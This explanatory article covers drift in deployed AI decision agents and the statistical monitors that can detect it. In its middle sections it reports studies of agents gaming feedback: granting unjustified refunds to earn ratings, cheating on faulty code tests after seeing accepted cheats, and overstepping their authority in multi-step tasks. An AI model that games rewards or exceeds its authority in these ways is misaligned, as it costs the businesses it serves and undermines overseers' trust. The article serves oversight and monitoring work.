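# Optimization, semantic and environmental drift in deployed AI decision agents

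## What drift means for an AI agent that makes business decisions

A decision agent is an AI system that chooses actions with real effects, such as refunds, discounts or bids, without a person approving each one. Newer agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can produce text and issue commands to other software. Businesses can already buy these agents. By the start of December 2026, Amazon Web Services had updated its customer service software with agents that predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

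A business usually has a gate that accepts or rejects each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The gate enforces hard limits, such as a maximum discount of 15%. Drift is a lasting change in the combined effect of many decisions, each of which may look acceptable. An agent can therefore pass the gate every time and still do growing harm over hundreds of decisions.

In *Decision Intelligence Runtime*, the data architect Artur Huk (2026) distinguished three kinds of drift. In optimization drift, the agent pursues its stated goal by raising costs to the permitted limit when nobody has told it to keep them low. For example, an agent meant to stop subscribers from cancelling might give almost the maximum discount to everyone who threatens to leave. In semantic drift, persuasive or emotional language leads the agent to act against the purpose of a rule, though the sums involved stay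 small. It might refund a slightly late parcel because the customer writes that a wedding is ruined. In environmental drift, the agent behaves as designed but conditions change. An advertising agent might keep winning auctions at permitted prices even though the customers it gains no longer bring in enough money to cover the cost of the ads.

Testing before launch cannot settle whether any of this will happen. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, that most such tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They also describe the field's shared terminology as still nascent, and this applies to the word "drift".

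### One decision from start to finish

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Huk, 2026) sets out the stages that a request should pass through, for example when a customer asks for a refund because a parcel came a day late. The design grew out of an automated trading system whose first version let the model call the broker directly. That version retried failed orders in loops, acted on old prices and sometimes bought the same position twice.

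The request triggers the agent. Software then gathers the context, in this case the order, the delivery date, the customer's history and the refund policy, and saves an exact copy of what it gives the model. The model uses this context to produce an explanation in ordinary prose and a separate, structured proposal that names the action, the order and the amount. The agent can only propose actions because it has no credentials for the payment system.

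The proposal then goes to the gate, which in Huk's design is ordinary code with no language model in it. The same proposal, context and time always produce the same verdict. The gate checks that the proposal has the right format, that this agent may take this type of action, that the amount is within the hard limit, and that the facts still hold. The last check matters because the facts can change while the model reasons, which can take many seconds. A sample configuration in Huk's *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* cancels a trade if the price has moved by more than 2% since the agent's copy of the context was made, or if that copy is more than 30 seconds old.

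If the gate accepts the proposal, the software carries out the action, using a key that prevents a second payment if a dropped connection causes a retry. A log then records the request, context, explanation, proposal, verdict and result under one identifier.

The gate checks only the structured proposal, which here is the refund and its amount. The explanation about the ruined wedding goes into the log for human auditors. Apart from locks on shared resources, the gate checks each proposal in isolation. If the cap on discounts is 15%, a 14.9% offer passes the first time and the five-hundredth time, because the check doesn't take earlier offers into account.

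### One wrong decision and many doubtful ones

A one-off error is a single decision that an observer can recognise as wrong without looking at any others. In Huk's example, an agent trading the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) misreads a decimal separator and takes 15.500 ETH, meaning fifteen and a half, for 15,500 ETH. The resulting order is worth about $40 million, above the hard limit of $50,000, so the gate rejects it and a human receives a notice. At the implied price of roughly $2,600 per ETH, the intended order was worth about $40,000 and would have gone through.

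The gate catches this error because it is so large. If the agent had turned 1.5 ETH into 15, the order would have come to about $39,000, and the gate would have let it pass. But anyone who compared the order with the instruction could still have found the mistake from the record of that one trade.

By contrast, a 14.9% discount may have been a good offer if the customer was valuable and about to leave. The damage depends on how many customers received the same offer and how many of them would have stayed for less, which can't be determined from a single record. An aggregate monitor is a program that computes this over many records, typically a rolling window of the most recent N decisions.

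The wedding refund is a more borderline case. A reviewer who knows the delivery time and the shop's rule can see from one record that the refund broke the rule. One such refund is a mistake, or perhaps a kindness a human clerk would also have allowed. It becomes part of drift when the share of such refunds rises and stays higher.

### A formal account

Some notation helps to keep the three kinds apart. It is a device for the discussion here and no part of Huk's scheme. Let *x* be a case that reaches the agent, including both the facts and whatever the customer writes. Let π_t be the agent's policy at time *t*, meaning the way it in fact turns cases into actions, whatever its instructions may be. Let r_t(x, a) be the payoff to the business when the agent takes action *a* in case *x*, with all costs counted. The average value of a decision is then

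V_t = E[r_t(x, π_t(x))],

where E is the average over the mix of cases arriving at time *t*. The gate guarantees that every action π_t(x) belongs to a permitted set. It guarantees nothing about V_t.

In optimization drift, the policy π_t changes while the cases and payoffs stay the same. The payoff *r* measures what the business cares about, which differs from the goal the agent was given, such as the share of subscribers who stay. As π_t moves towards the cap, that share can rise while V_t falls, so a dashboard that tracks only the agent's goal may show an improvement.

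In environmental drift, the payoff r_t changes. For example, the same bid for the same advertising slot used to bring in more than it cost and now brings in less.

Semantic drift also requires distinguishing the facts of a case from its message. A refund rule refers only to the facts, but an agent that yields to persuasion acts differently on the same facts when the message changes. V_t can then fall either because persuasive messages become more common, which changes the mix of cases, or because the agent yields to them more readily, which changes π_t.

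These kinds of drift can occur together. In an invented example, a shop loses $20 on each refund its rules forbid, and 5% of complaints about late parcels include an emotional story. If the agent gives in to 60% of these stories, wrongful refunds cost 0.05 × 0.60 × $20 = $0.60 per complaint. Customers hear that the stories work, and the share of complaints that include one rises to 25%. The cost rises to $3.00 per complaint, though the agent behaves exactly as before. If stored records of satisfied customers then lead the agent to give in to 80% of the stories, the cost reaches $4.00.

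The agent's share of the $3.40 increase depends on the order in which the changes are counted. In the order described above, the customers account for $2.40 and the agent for $1.00. In the reverse order, the agent accounts for $0.20 and the customers for $3.20. When two parts change together, there is no unique way to divide the loss between them, and the shop's accounts will show only the total.

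### How an unchanged model can behave differently

The policy π_t can change even if nobody retrains the model, because the model's input contains much more than the customer's request. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and in most deployments they then stay fixed. The policy can be written more accurately as π_t(x) = M(p_t, h_t, x), where M is the fixed model, p_t the standing instructions, h_t the accumulated history and x the current case. A change in either p_t or h_t can alter the policy.

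Memory is the best-documented way for an agent's refund decisions to drift. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of a customer service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings they earned. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test queries. Its conduct was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. Ten queries is a coarse measure, so the collapse may have been less sudden than it appears. Evidence for the role of memory is stronger, and comes from a separate test of seven models on 40 cases with hand-written histories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had scored well in the past but harmed users or the business. Without the histories,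 no model did so.

Precedents set by other agents can have the same effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and forbade them to cheat to pass it. The agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The share that cheated rose from 4% when the record held only honest work to 94% when it held a cheat marked as accepted. The models were released products with fixed weights, and the instructions were the same. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the gap nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes, which suggests that the habit depended on the conversation history.

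Susceptibility varies a great deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All of the experiments concerned code, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. It is reasonable to worry that a refund agent that consults a file of approved refunds would follow bad precedents as readily, but these results don't settle whether it would.

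Drift can also come from the instructions, which people edit all the time. In one of Vaid's comparisons, cheating occurred in 30 of 68 cases when a single sentence stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why the company's programming agent got worse in March and April 2026. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added a standing instruction limiting the length of replies. The service that supplies the underlying model to outside developers was unaffected. Each change reached different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

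Sometimes a model changes without the knowledge of the business that rents it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine providers they examined let customers request a particular release by its versioned name, but only two published a central list of which release each general name currently stood for. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reached was the one in the published safety evaluation.

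A model can also change while its versioned name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 hosted model services for more than four months. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the first word or word fragment of the reply and found 37 likely changes across 29 of the services. Their method can detect a single step of further training, and it also reacts to new hardware or software, so many of these changes may have had no effect a customer would notice.

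Finally, customers may change while the agent and its model stay the same. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (November 2026) described a bot that phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers. A retention agent tested on human callers would then have to handle bots that can keep asking for a better offer indefinitely. The agent would apply the same policy to cases its designers had rarely or never tested.

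### Flaws that were there from the first day

An agent can also be wrong at a constant rate from its first hour. If the shop in the example above loses $3.00 per complaint, it will have lost $1,500 after 500 complaints and $3,000 after 1,000, even though V_t hasn't changed. A growing total loss is therefore not evidence of drift unless the loss per decision also changes.

Detecting a constant flaw and detecting drift require different tests. A good trial before launch can reveal a constant flaw, but comparing this month with last month will not, because both months are equally bad. If a change begins in week ten, the monthly comparison can reveal it, but the trial will not. To catch both problems, a monitor needs to compare the agent's decisions with its own past decisions and with a fixed standard, such as the largest average discount the business can afford.

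Huk uses "drift" for both conditions. The term applies whenever an agent's aggregate behaviour departs from what is healthy for the business while each action remains compliant, so it includes a retention agent that offers 14.9% to everybody from day one. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word differently, for agents that overstep their authority during tasks with several steps. Among tasks where an agent did so at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of repeated runs, which suggests a stable tendency rather than a change, at least between runs.

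*Agent Drift* (2026) uses "drift" to mean gradual decline over a long series of interactions, and reports that it became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That figure follows from the assumptions of a simulation and was not measured in any deployed agent.

An agent can be unsafe from the start and still get worse with use. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries, then ran three rounds of related tasks and stored each response for later use. In one condition, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but burdensome answers. On tasks that involved tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 73.5% of cases in the first round and 94.0% in the third. Most of the unsafe behavior was therefore present in the first round, given the misleading memory, and about 20 percentage points developed with use.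 Agents did not always get worse. Without the biased feedback, Qwen3-Next-80B's unsafe rate on question-and-answer tasks fell slightly, from 84.2% to 79.6%, though it was still unsafe in most cases.

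## Detecting small shifts: control charts from the 1920s to the 1950s

An aggregate monitor has to distinguish a real change in an average from random variation. Factories faced the same problem a century ago. Inspectors checked items one by one and rejected the bad ones, much as a gate rejects proposals. This protected customers but gave little warning that a machine was getting worse. In a memorandum of May 16, 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a chart for monitoring the process itself, according to NIST. He published a book on the subject in 1931.

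Shewhart distinguished chance variation, which comes from many small influences that are always present, from variation with an assignable cause that can be found and removed, such as a worn tool. An operator who treats chance variation as if it had such a cause, and corrects a machine by the full amount of each random error, doubles the variance of the output, because each item then includes the previous error as well as its own. A manager who rewrites an agent's instructions after every generous discount similarly risks making its discounts more variable.

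A Shewhart chart plots measurements in order, with a centre line at the usual mean μ0 and limits three standard deviations (3σ) above and below it. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, only about 1 in 370 falls outside the limits by chance, so a point outside them justifies looking for a cause.

Suppose that an agent's discounts average 8% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the gate rejects anything above 15%. The chart's limits are then 2% and 14%. If the mean rises to 10%, the share of proposals above the cap rises from about 1 in 4,300 to about 1 in 160 under a normal model, so the gate still passes more than 99% of them. About 1 discount in 44 now falls outside the chart's limits, so the chart detects the shift sooner than the gate but still takes about 44 discounts on average.

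The gate works rather like a Shewhart chart with a single limit, here 3.5 standard deviations above the old mean. Both test each decision separately, so ten discounts in a row between 10% and 13% trigger nothing. Factories tried adding rules, such as an alarm after a long run of points on one side of the centre line. These rules make the chart more sensitive, but the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that they also make false alarms much more frequent.

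### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a way to combine the evidence from successive measurements, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds it up from a plain running total of the deviations from μ0. While nothing has changed, that total averages zero, but it wanders further from zero as measurements accumulate, so no fixed limit suits it. Page's version corrects this:

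S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ0 − k), starting from S_0 = 0,

with an alarm when S_t exceeds h. Here x_t is the latest measurement and S_t the running total after it. The allowance k, subtracted every time, pulls the total down while the mean stays at μ0. Taking the maximum with zero discards negative totals, so a long spell of low discounts can't offset a later run of high ones. The alarm limit h sets how much evidence the monitor requires.

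To detect a rise of size δ, the best choice of k is δ/2. For a rise from 8% to 10%, k is 1 percentage point, or half a standard deviation. A common choice of h is five standard deviations, here 10 points. The monitor therefore adds up each discount's excess over 9% and raises an alarm once the total passes 10. An invented run of discounts after the change might look like this:

| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
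|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount (%) | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| S_t | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The alarm comes at the tenth decision, although no discount exceeded 13%. An investigator can start with the decisions just after S_t was last zero, because the change probably began there. The new mean is roughly μ0 + k + S_t/N, where N is the number of decisions since that zero. In this run, the estimate is 8 + 1 + 12/10 = 10.2%.

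This value of k works because a discount of 9% is equally probable under a mean of 8% and a mean of 10%, and any higher discount is more probable under 10%. In this example, the total S_t is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the recent discounts are under the two means. A total of 10 means that the recent discounts are e^5, or about 148, times as probable under a mean of 10% as under a mean of 8%. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that when a shift of the chosen size comes at the least favourable moment, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects it sooner on average.

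The same logic works for yes-or-no decisions, with a different allowance. Suppose a shop wants to know whether the share of complaints ending in a refund has risen from 5% to 10%. The formula that Bourazas gives for counts sets the allowance at about 0.072, so every refund adds 0.928 to the total and every refusal subtracts 0.072. The total tends to fall at a refund rate of 5% and rise at 10%.

### Averages over recent decisions

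A rolling mean is easier to explain to a manager. It averages the last *w* decisions, and if they are independent its standard deviation is σ/√w. With a window of 100 discounts, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.2 points, so a three-sigma limit is 8.6%. After the move to 10%, the average takes roughly 30 new decisions to reach that limit, because the window still contains 70 old ones. A shorter window drops the old decisions faster, but its mean is noisier, so its limits have to be wider.

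An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, lets old decisions fade gradually. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, trace its use in control charts to S. W. Roberts in 1959. The formula is

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1),

where z_t is the current average and λ is the weight on the newest measurement. With λ = 0.2, the latest discount counts for 20%, the one before it for 16%, and the one before that for 12.8%. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, an EWMA has the same long-run control limits as a rolling mean of *w* measurements if λ = 2/(w + 1), so λ = 0.2 corresponds to a window of nine.

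### False alarms and detection delay

The usual measure of a chart's performance is its average run length, the expected number of measurements before it signals. This should be long while nothing has changed, because any signal then is a false alarm, and short once the mean has shifted, because it is then the average detection delay. Raising h makes false alarms less frequent but detection slower.

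The one-sided formula above watches only for rises. With k at half a standard deviation and h at five, it gives a false alarm about once in 931 decisions, according to the tables of the software company SAS. Most users also run a mirror-image CUSUM for falls, and with both running a false alarm comes about once in 465. The average delay after a one-sigma rise is 10.4 decisions either way. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the following run lengths, here applied to the discount example:

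| Mean discount | Shewhart chart, 3σ limits | Two-sided CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (no change) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 9% | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 10% | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 12% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 14% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The table makes the Shewhart chart look slightly better than it is, because that chart gives more false alarms than the other two. When Lucas and Saccucci set a Shewhart chart and an EWMA to give one false alarm per 500 measurements, the Shewhart chart took 54.6 measurements on average to detect a one-sigma shift and the EWMA took 10.9. The Shewhart chart is faster for very large shifts, so many factories run it alongside a CUSUM.

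If every order is worth $100, the move from 8% to 10% costs the shop $2 per decision. The shop loses about $21 on average before the CUSUM signals and about $88 before the Shewhart chart does. If it waits for the gate to reject a proposal, it loses about $320. Somebody would still have to recognise that one rejection as a sign of a wider change.

Average run lengths can be misleading because false alarms arrive at irregular intervals. A chart that averages one false alarm every 465 decisions still has nearly a 20% chance of giving one within the first 100. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, the one-sided CUSUM would give a false alarm about once a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

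The time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. According to an approximation by David Siegmund, given in Bourazas, raising h from five standard deviations to twelve reduces false alarms to about one in a million decisions, or one in nearly three years for this agent. The average delay rises only from 10 decisions to about 24. For a busy agent, the reduction in false alarms is well worth the longer delay, provided that the formula's assumptions hold.

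### Where an agent's decisions break the assumptions

These run lengths assume that decisions are independent. They are not if the agent consults its own past decisions, or if many customers saw the same promotion. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm in 200 measurements gives one in 38 when successive measurements have a correlation of 0.5, and one in 743 when the correlation is −0.5.

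The standard remedy is to predict each measurement from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors. This works, but it makes lasting shifts harder to detect. If successive measurements have a correlation of 0.5, a lasting rise of 2 points raises the first error by 2 points but later errors by only 1, because the predictions also rise by half the shift. The method also requires a period in which the dependence between measurements was stable, and an agent whose memory keeps growing may never have had one.

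A second assumption is that μ0 and σ are known and constant. In practice, someone estimates them from early decisions, and a small error can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true average is 8% but the monitor's baseline is 7.5%, the one-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 142 decisions instead of once every 931, according to the SAS tables. An error of that size is possible when the baseline comes from 25 decisions, since their average has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends wider limits to compensate. In its example with 100 baseline measurements, the EWMA's limits widen from 2.9 to 3.4 times its standard deviation.

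A chart can catch a flaw that was there from the first day if μ0 is a fixed standard instead of an estimate. The same chapter gives the example of hole diameters in surgical tables, where monitoring starts from the design specification without a study of past output.

The charts also depend on a fixed mix of cases. Suppose the agent gives long-standing customers a 10% discount and new customers 6%, and the two groups are equally common. If new customers stop coming, the average discount rises from 8% to 10% and the CUSUM signals, though the agent treats each group as before. The chart can also make the worse error of missing a real change. If the agent starts giving long-standing customers 14% just as their share falls to a quarter, the average stays at exactly 8% and the chart doesn't signal.

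Finally, the normal model may be badly wrong. An agent that gives 14.9% to just over half of its customers and nothing to the rest also averages 8%, but its standard deviation is more than 7 points. A rise in the average to 10% is then only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and detecting it takes far more than ten decisions.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. A team that reruns it after every decision risks another false alarm each time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a common method for checking language models that score other models' work. The method repeats a test on a rolling window with each new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

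Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often someone checks the results. Most of them work like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each new decision at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, its wealth doesn't grow on average, and an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits the chance of it ever reaching $c to 1/c. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. In the discount example, the monitor could multiply its wealth by e^((x−9)/2) after each discount of x%. A 12% discount multiplies it by 4.5, and an 8% discount by 0.61.

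This is the CUSUM's likelihood ratio without the reset to zero, so the wealth keeps shrinking while discounts average 8%. After 100 ordinary decisions, it takes about another 100 at the new mean to get back to $1. E-detectors, which *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes as the change-detection counterpart of these tests, can avoid this delay by in effect starting a new bet at every decision. In exchange, they guarantee only a minimum average run length, as a CUSUM does.

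Conformal test martingales are a version of the betting test that needs no normal model. The monitor scores how strange each new case is and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely, then every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. A run of unusually strange cases makes the wealth grow.

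A plain conformal test also reacts to harmless changes in the case mix. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. When the second monitor detects a new mix, the main monitor reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones. On medical spending data with a harmless shift, the standard test raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. The weighted test detected harmful changes on three datasets after 116 to 190 observations on average, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracked errors directly.

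Prinster and colleagues tested prediction models, but the idea also applies to decision agents. If the inputs are the facts about each customer and the output is the discount, a change that reweighting cannot explain is evidence that the agent's policy has changed. However, the theory requires that new data depend on the values of past data but not on their order, a condition that early versions of the paper omitted. An agent that gives most weight to its latest precedents would violate this requirement.

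A simpler way to handle a changing mix of cases is to monitor each type separately. In Li's experiments, a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered a monitor that pooled all topics, but monitors for each topic detected it. However, each separate monitor receives fewer decisions. If a customer group makes up a twentieth of the traffic, a delay of ten decisions within that group means a delay of about 200 decisions overall.

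Dependence between successive scores remains the hardest problem. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a conformal monitor to forecasting models that a small program corrected as results came in, adapting faster after an alarm. On unaltered real data, the monitor fired in all 135 runs, although its guarantee allowed false alarms in only about 7. Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, but the monitor also fired in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. The same code fired in at most 1 run of 60 when given independent scores, so the false alarms came from dependence between the scores rather than an error in the code.

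During a burst of errors in the weather data, the response to repeated alarms also raised one model's peak error to about twelve times its level without the monitor. A circuit breaker that tightens an agent's limits after each alarm would likewise change the decisions its monitor checks next. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitor on data known to contain no change before trusting its stated error rate.

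Another way to handle dependence is to control part of the data. Li kept a fixed set of examples with human scores and had the scoring model re-score randomly chosen ones at regular intervals. Because the examples never change, a lasting change in the scores must come from the scoring model. The method detected a silent change of model version in 60 of 60 runs. A shop could send its agent a fixed set of invented customers. This would detect a new model or edited instructions, but not changes in the real customers. If the test ran without the agent's accumulated memory, it would also miss drift caused by that memory.

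All of these methods depend on what the monitor measures. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure chosen in advance may have little or no power to detect the change that occurs, and uses the betting approach to adapt the measure as data accumulate. For a business, the most relevant measure is often the profit from each decision, which may not be known for months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers substitute measures for risk decisions with this delay. The average discount is a poor substitute when customers become less profitable, because it can stay at 8% while every discount loses money.

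## Environmental drift: when the world changes and the rule does not, 1986 to 2026

Machine learning researchers have studied concept drift, a close relative of environmental drift, since 1986. That year Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger described STAGGER, a program that learned, one example at a time, which objects belonged to a category. In a test that later researchers often reused, the category's definition changed without warning from "small and red" to "green or circular" to "medium or large". STAGGER had to work out whether a wrong prediction was noise or the first sign that the definition had changed.

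The standard vocabulary comes from *A survey on concept drift adaptation* (2014) by João Gama and four co-authors. Let *x* be the facts a model receives and *y* the outcome it predicts. P(x) is how common each kind of case is, and P(y|x) is how probable each outcome is for a given case. Suppose a model predicts whether a new customer will spend more than $5. If more students sign up, P(x) changes. If students start spending less than they used to, P(y|x) changes, and what the model learned about students is no longer true. A change in P(y|x) is called real concept drift, and a change in P(x) alone is called virtual drift.

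The distinction depends partly on what the business records. If the model has no information about who is a student, a growing share of students will look like a change in P(y|x), because customers with the same recorded facts now spend less on average.

### Two detectors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and three colleagues published in 2004, tracks a model's error rate. Each time a true outcome arrives, DDM updates *p*, the share of predictions that have been wrong so far, and its standard error, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of outcomes. In a stable world, a learning model's error rate should fall or level off, so DDM stores *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. If *p* + *s* later exceeds the stored *p* by twice the stored *s*, DDM issues a warning and starts saving new examples. If the excess reaches three times the stored *s*, DDM signals drift,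 and the system replaces the old model with one trained on the examples saved since the warning.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 cases and in 20% of cases after that. The stored *s* is 0.95 percentage points, so DDM signals drift when *p* + *s* reaches about 12.8%. If errors arrive exactly at the expected rate, this takes about 240 new outcomes. If the change comes after 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, it takes about 640, because the old successes dilute the new errors. A CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to zero.

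ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with old data differently. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent outcomes with no fixed length. After each new outcome, it tries cutting the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it discards the oldest data and tests again. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. In the basic version, the threshold is

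ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their sum, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm at each step. With δ at 5%, the two halves of a window of 4,000 outcomes must differ by 8 percentage points. With 400 outcomes they must differ by 23 points, so ADWIN would miss a rise in errors from 10% to 20%. A practical version uses the observed variance to set lower thresholds. Unlike a CUSUM, ADWIN needs neither a known baseline nor a guess at the size of the change.

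### Waiting for the outcome

When DDM and ADWIN track errors, they cannot detect a change until the true outcomes arrive. For example, an advertising agent might win 200 customers a day for a business that needs 90 days to find out what a customer is worth. If new customers suddenly become less valuable, the first outcome that reflects the change arrives 90 days later, by which time the agent has acquired another 18,000 customers. The 240 outcomes that DDM needs then arrive in little more than a day, so a better statistical test could shorten the delay by at most about a day.

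The business never observes some outcomes because it learns the value only of customers it wins. If the agent stops bidding for students, the business will have no data on whether students have become profitable again.

A monitor that looks only at inputs and outputs doesn't have to wait to see how decisions turn out. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the programs that control mobile networks. It compares live inputs and outputs with a reference from training and raises an alarm only if the difference lasts. The system would then try, in order, recalibrating the program, retraining it, replacing it with another, and falling back on simple fixed rules. The paper leaves the choice of test and threshold to later work. Its emulation only recorded that a drift event had occurred, so it provides no evidence of how well such a monitor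 detects real changes.

If the same kinds of customers now spend half as much but the agent treats them as before, such a monitor cannot detect the change, whatever test it uses.

### A permitted purchase that loses money

Concept drift research mostly examines whether a model's predictions are still accurate, while environmental drift in Huk's sense concerns whether an agent's actions are still profitable. Either problem can occur without the other. If a customer's value falls from $12 to $9, a model that still predicts $12 is wrong, but acquiring that customer for $5 is still a good decision. If the value falls to $4, the model may predict it perfectly while the agent loses money by paying $5, because its instructions are to win as many customers as possible for up to $5 each and do not mention comparing price with value. An error-rate detector would raise an alarm only in the first case.

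Huk gives the example of an agent with a $5 cap, taken here as a limit on the cost of winning one customer. The lifetime value of a customer, meaning everything the business can expect to earn from them, has fallen to $4. The gate still permits a $5 purchase, which loses $1. Only purchases at the cap lose that much, although Huk writes that every permitted bid now does. A customer won for $4 breaks even, and one won for $3 earns $1.

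Huk proposes to detect the problem with a rolling return on investment, which compares what recent purchases earned with what they cost. This average can hide losses. If prices are spread evenly between $2 and $5, the average customer costs $3.50 and yields a $0.50 profit, a healthy 14% return. Yet of every 300 purchases, the 100 that cost more than $4 lose $50 in total, while the other 200 earn $200. Lowering the cap to $4 would raise the profit from $150 to $200. Grouping purchases by price would reveal these losses. In Huk's example, the market price also rises. If every customer costs between $4 and $5, the average return falls to −11%, and even the overall return should reveal the problem.

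A monitor can detect a loss only if it uses the right value for a customer, and lifetime value is itself a forecast. If a customer costs $5 to win and is now worth $4, a monitor that still uses an old estimate of $6 will compute a return of +20% when the true return is −20%. For the agent that wins 200 customers a day, a loss of $1 on each comes to $18,000 during the 90-day wait. The business could watch an earlier signal, such as the share of new customers who order again within a week, but that works only if early orders still predict later spending, and this relationship can drift too.

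### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them, depended on forecasts of this kind. On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced in its quarterly results that it would close the service. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the service had lost about $304 million in the third quarter after buying homes for more than the company now expected to sell them for. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032.

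Environmental drift may explain some of the errors in Zillow's home-price forecasts. House prices had soared during the pandemic, so a model that had learned from rapid growth would overpay when growth slowed. But the forecasts may also have had a wide margin of error from the beginning. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said was far greater than the company had expected. The letter to shareholders that accompanied the results reported large errors in both directions: the programme swung from a gain of almost 6% per home in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth. If drift were the whole explanation, forecasts should have been sound up to some date and consistently too high afterwards, but quarterly totals are too coarse to show whether they were.

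Strategy also mattered, because the company was buying three homes for every one it sold and kept committing money before it knew how its earlier purchases had turned out. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021), Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, citing a renovation backlog and limited operating capacity. A backlog makes forecasting harder because homes sell later and the company has to predict prices further ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow found prices too hard to forecast six months out and thought the business would need too much capital.

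Zillow held so many homes that modest pricing errors caused large losses. It planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. Overestimating their prices by 5% would cost $20,000 per home and $140 million in total. The changing market probably explains when the losses came, but their size is due more to forecasts that were never accurate enough for a company buying homes that quickly.

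### The drinks maker's holiday labels

A drinks manufacturer's AI system reportedly failed after the labels on its cans changed. CNBC published the case on March 1, 2026, in an article by Barbara Booth about "silent failure at scale", according to Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*. The details here come from retellings of that article, and the retellings don't fully agree. Virtuwise says the manufacturer produced too many cans because the system did not recognise new holiday labels. *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See* puts the excess at hundreds of thousands of cans and adds that the system took the unfamiliar labels for defects. Presumably it then called for replacements.

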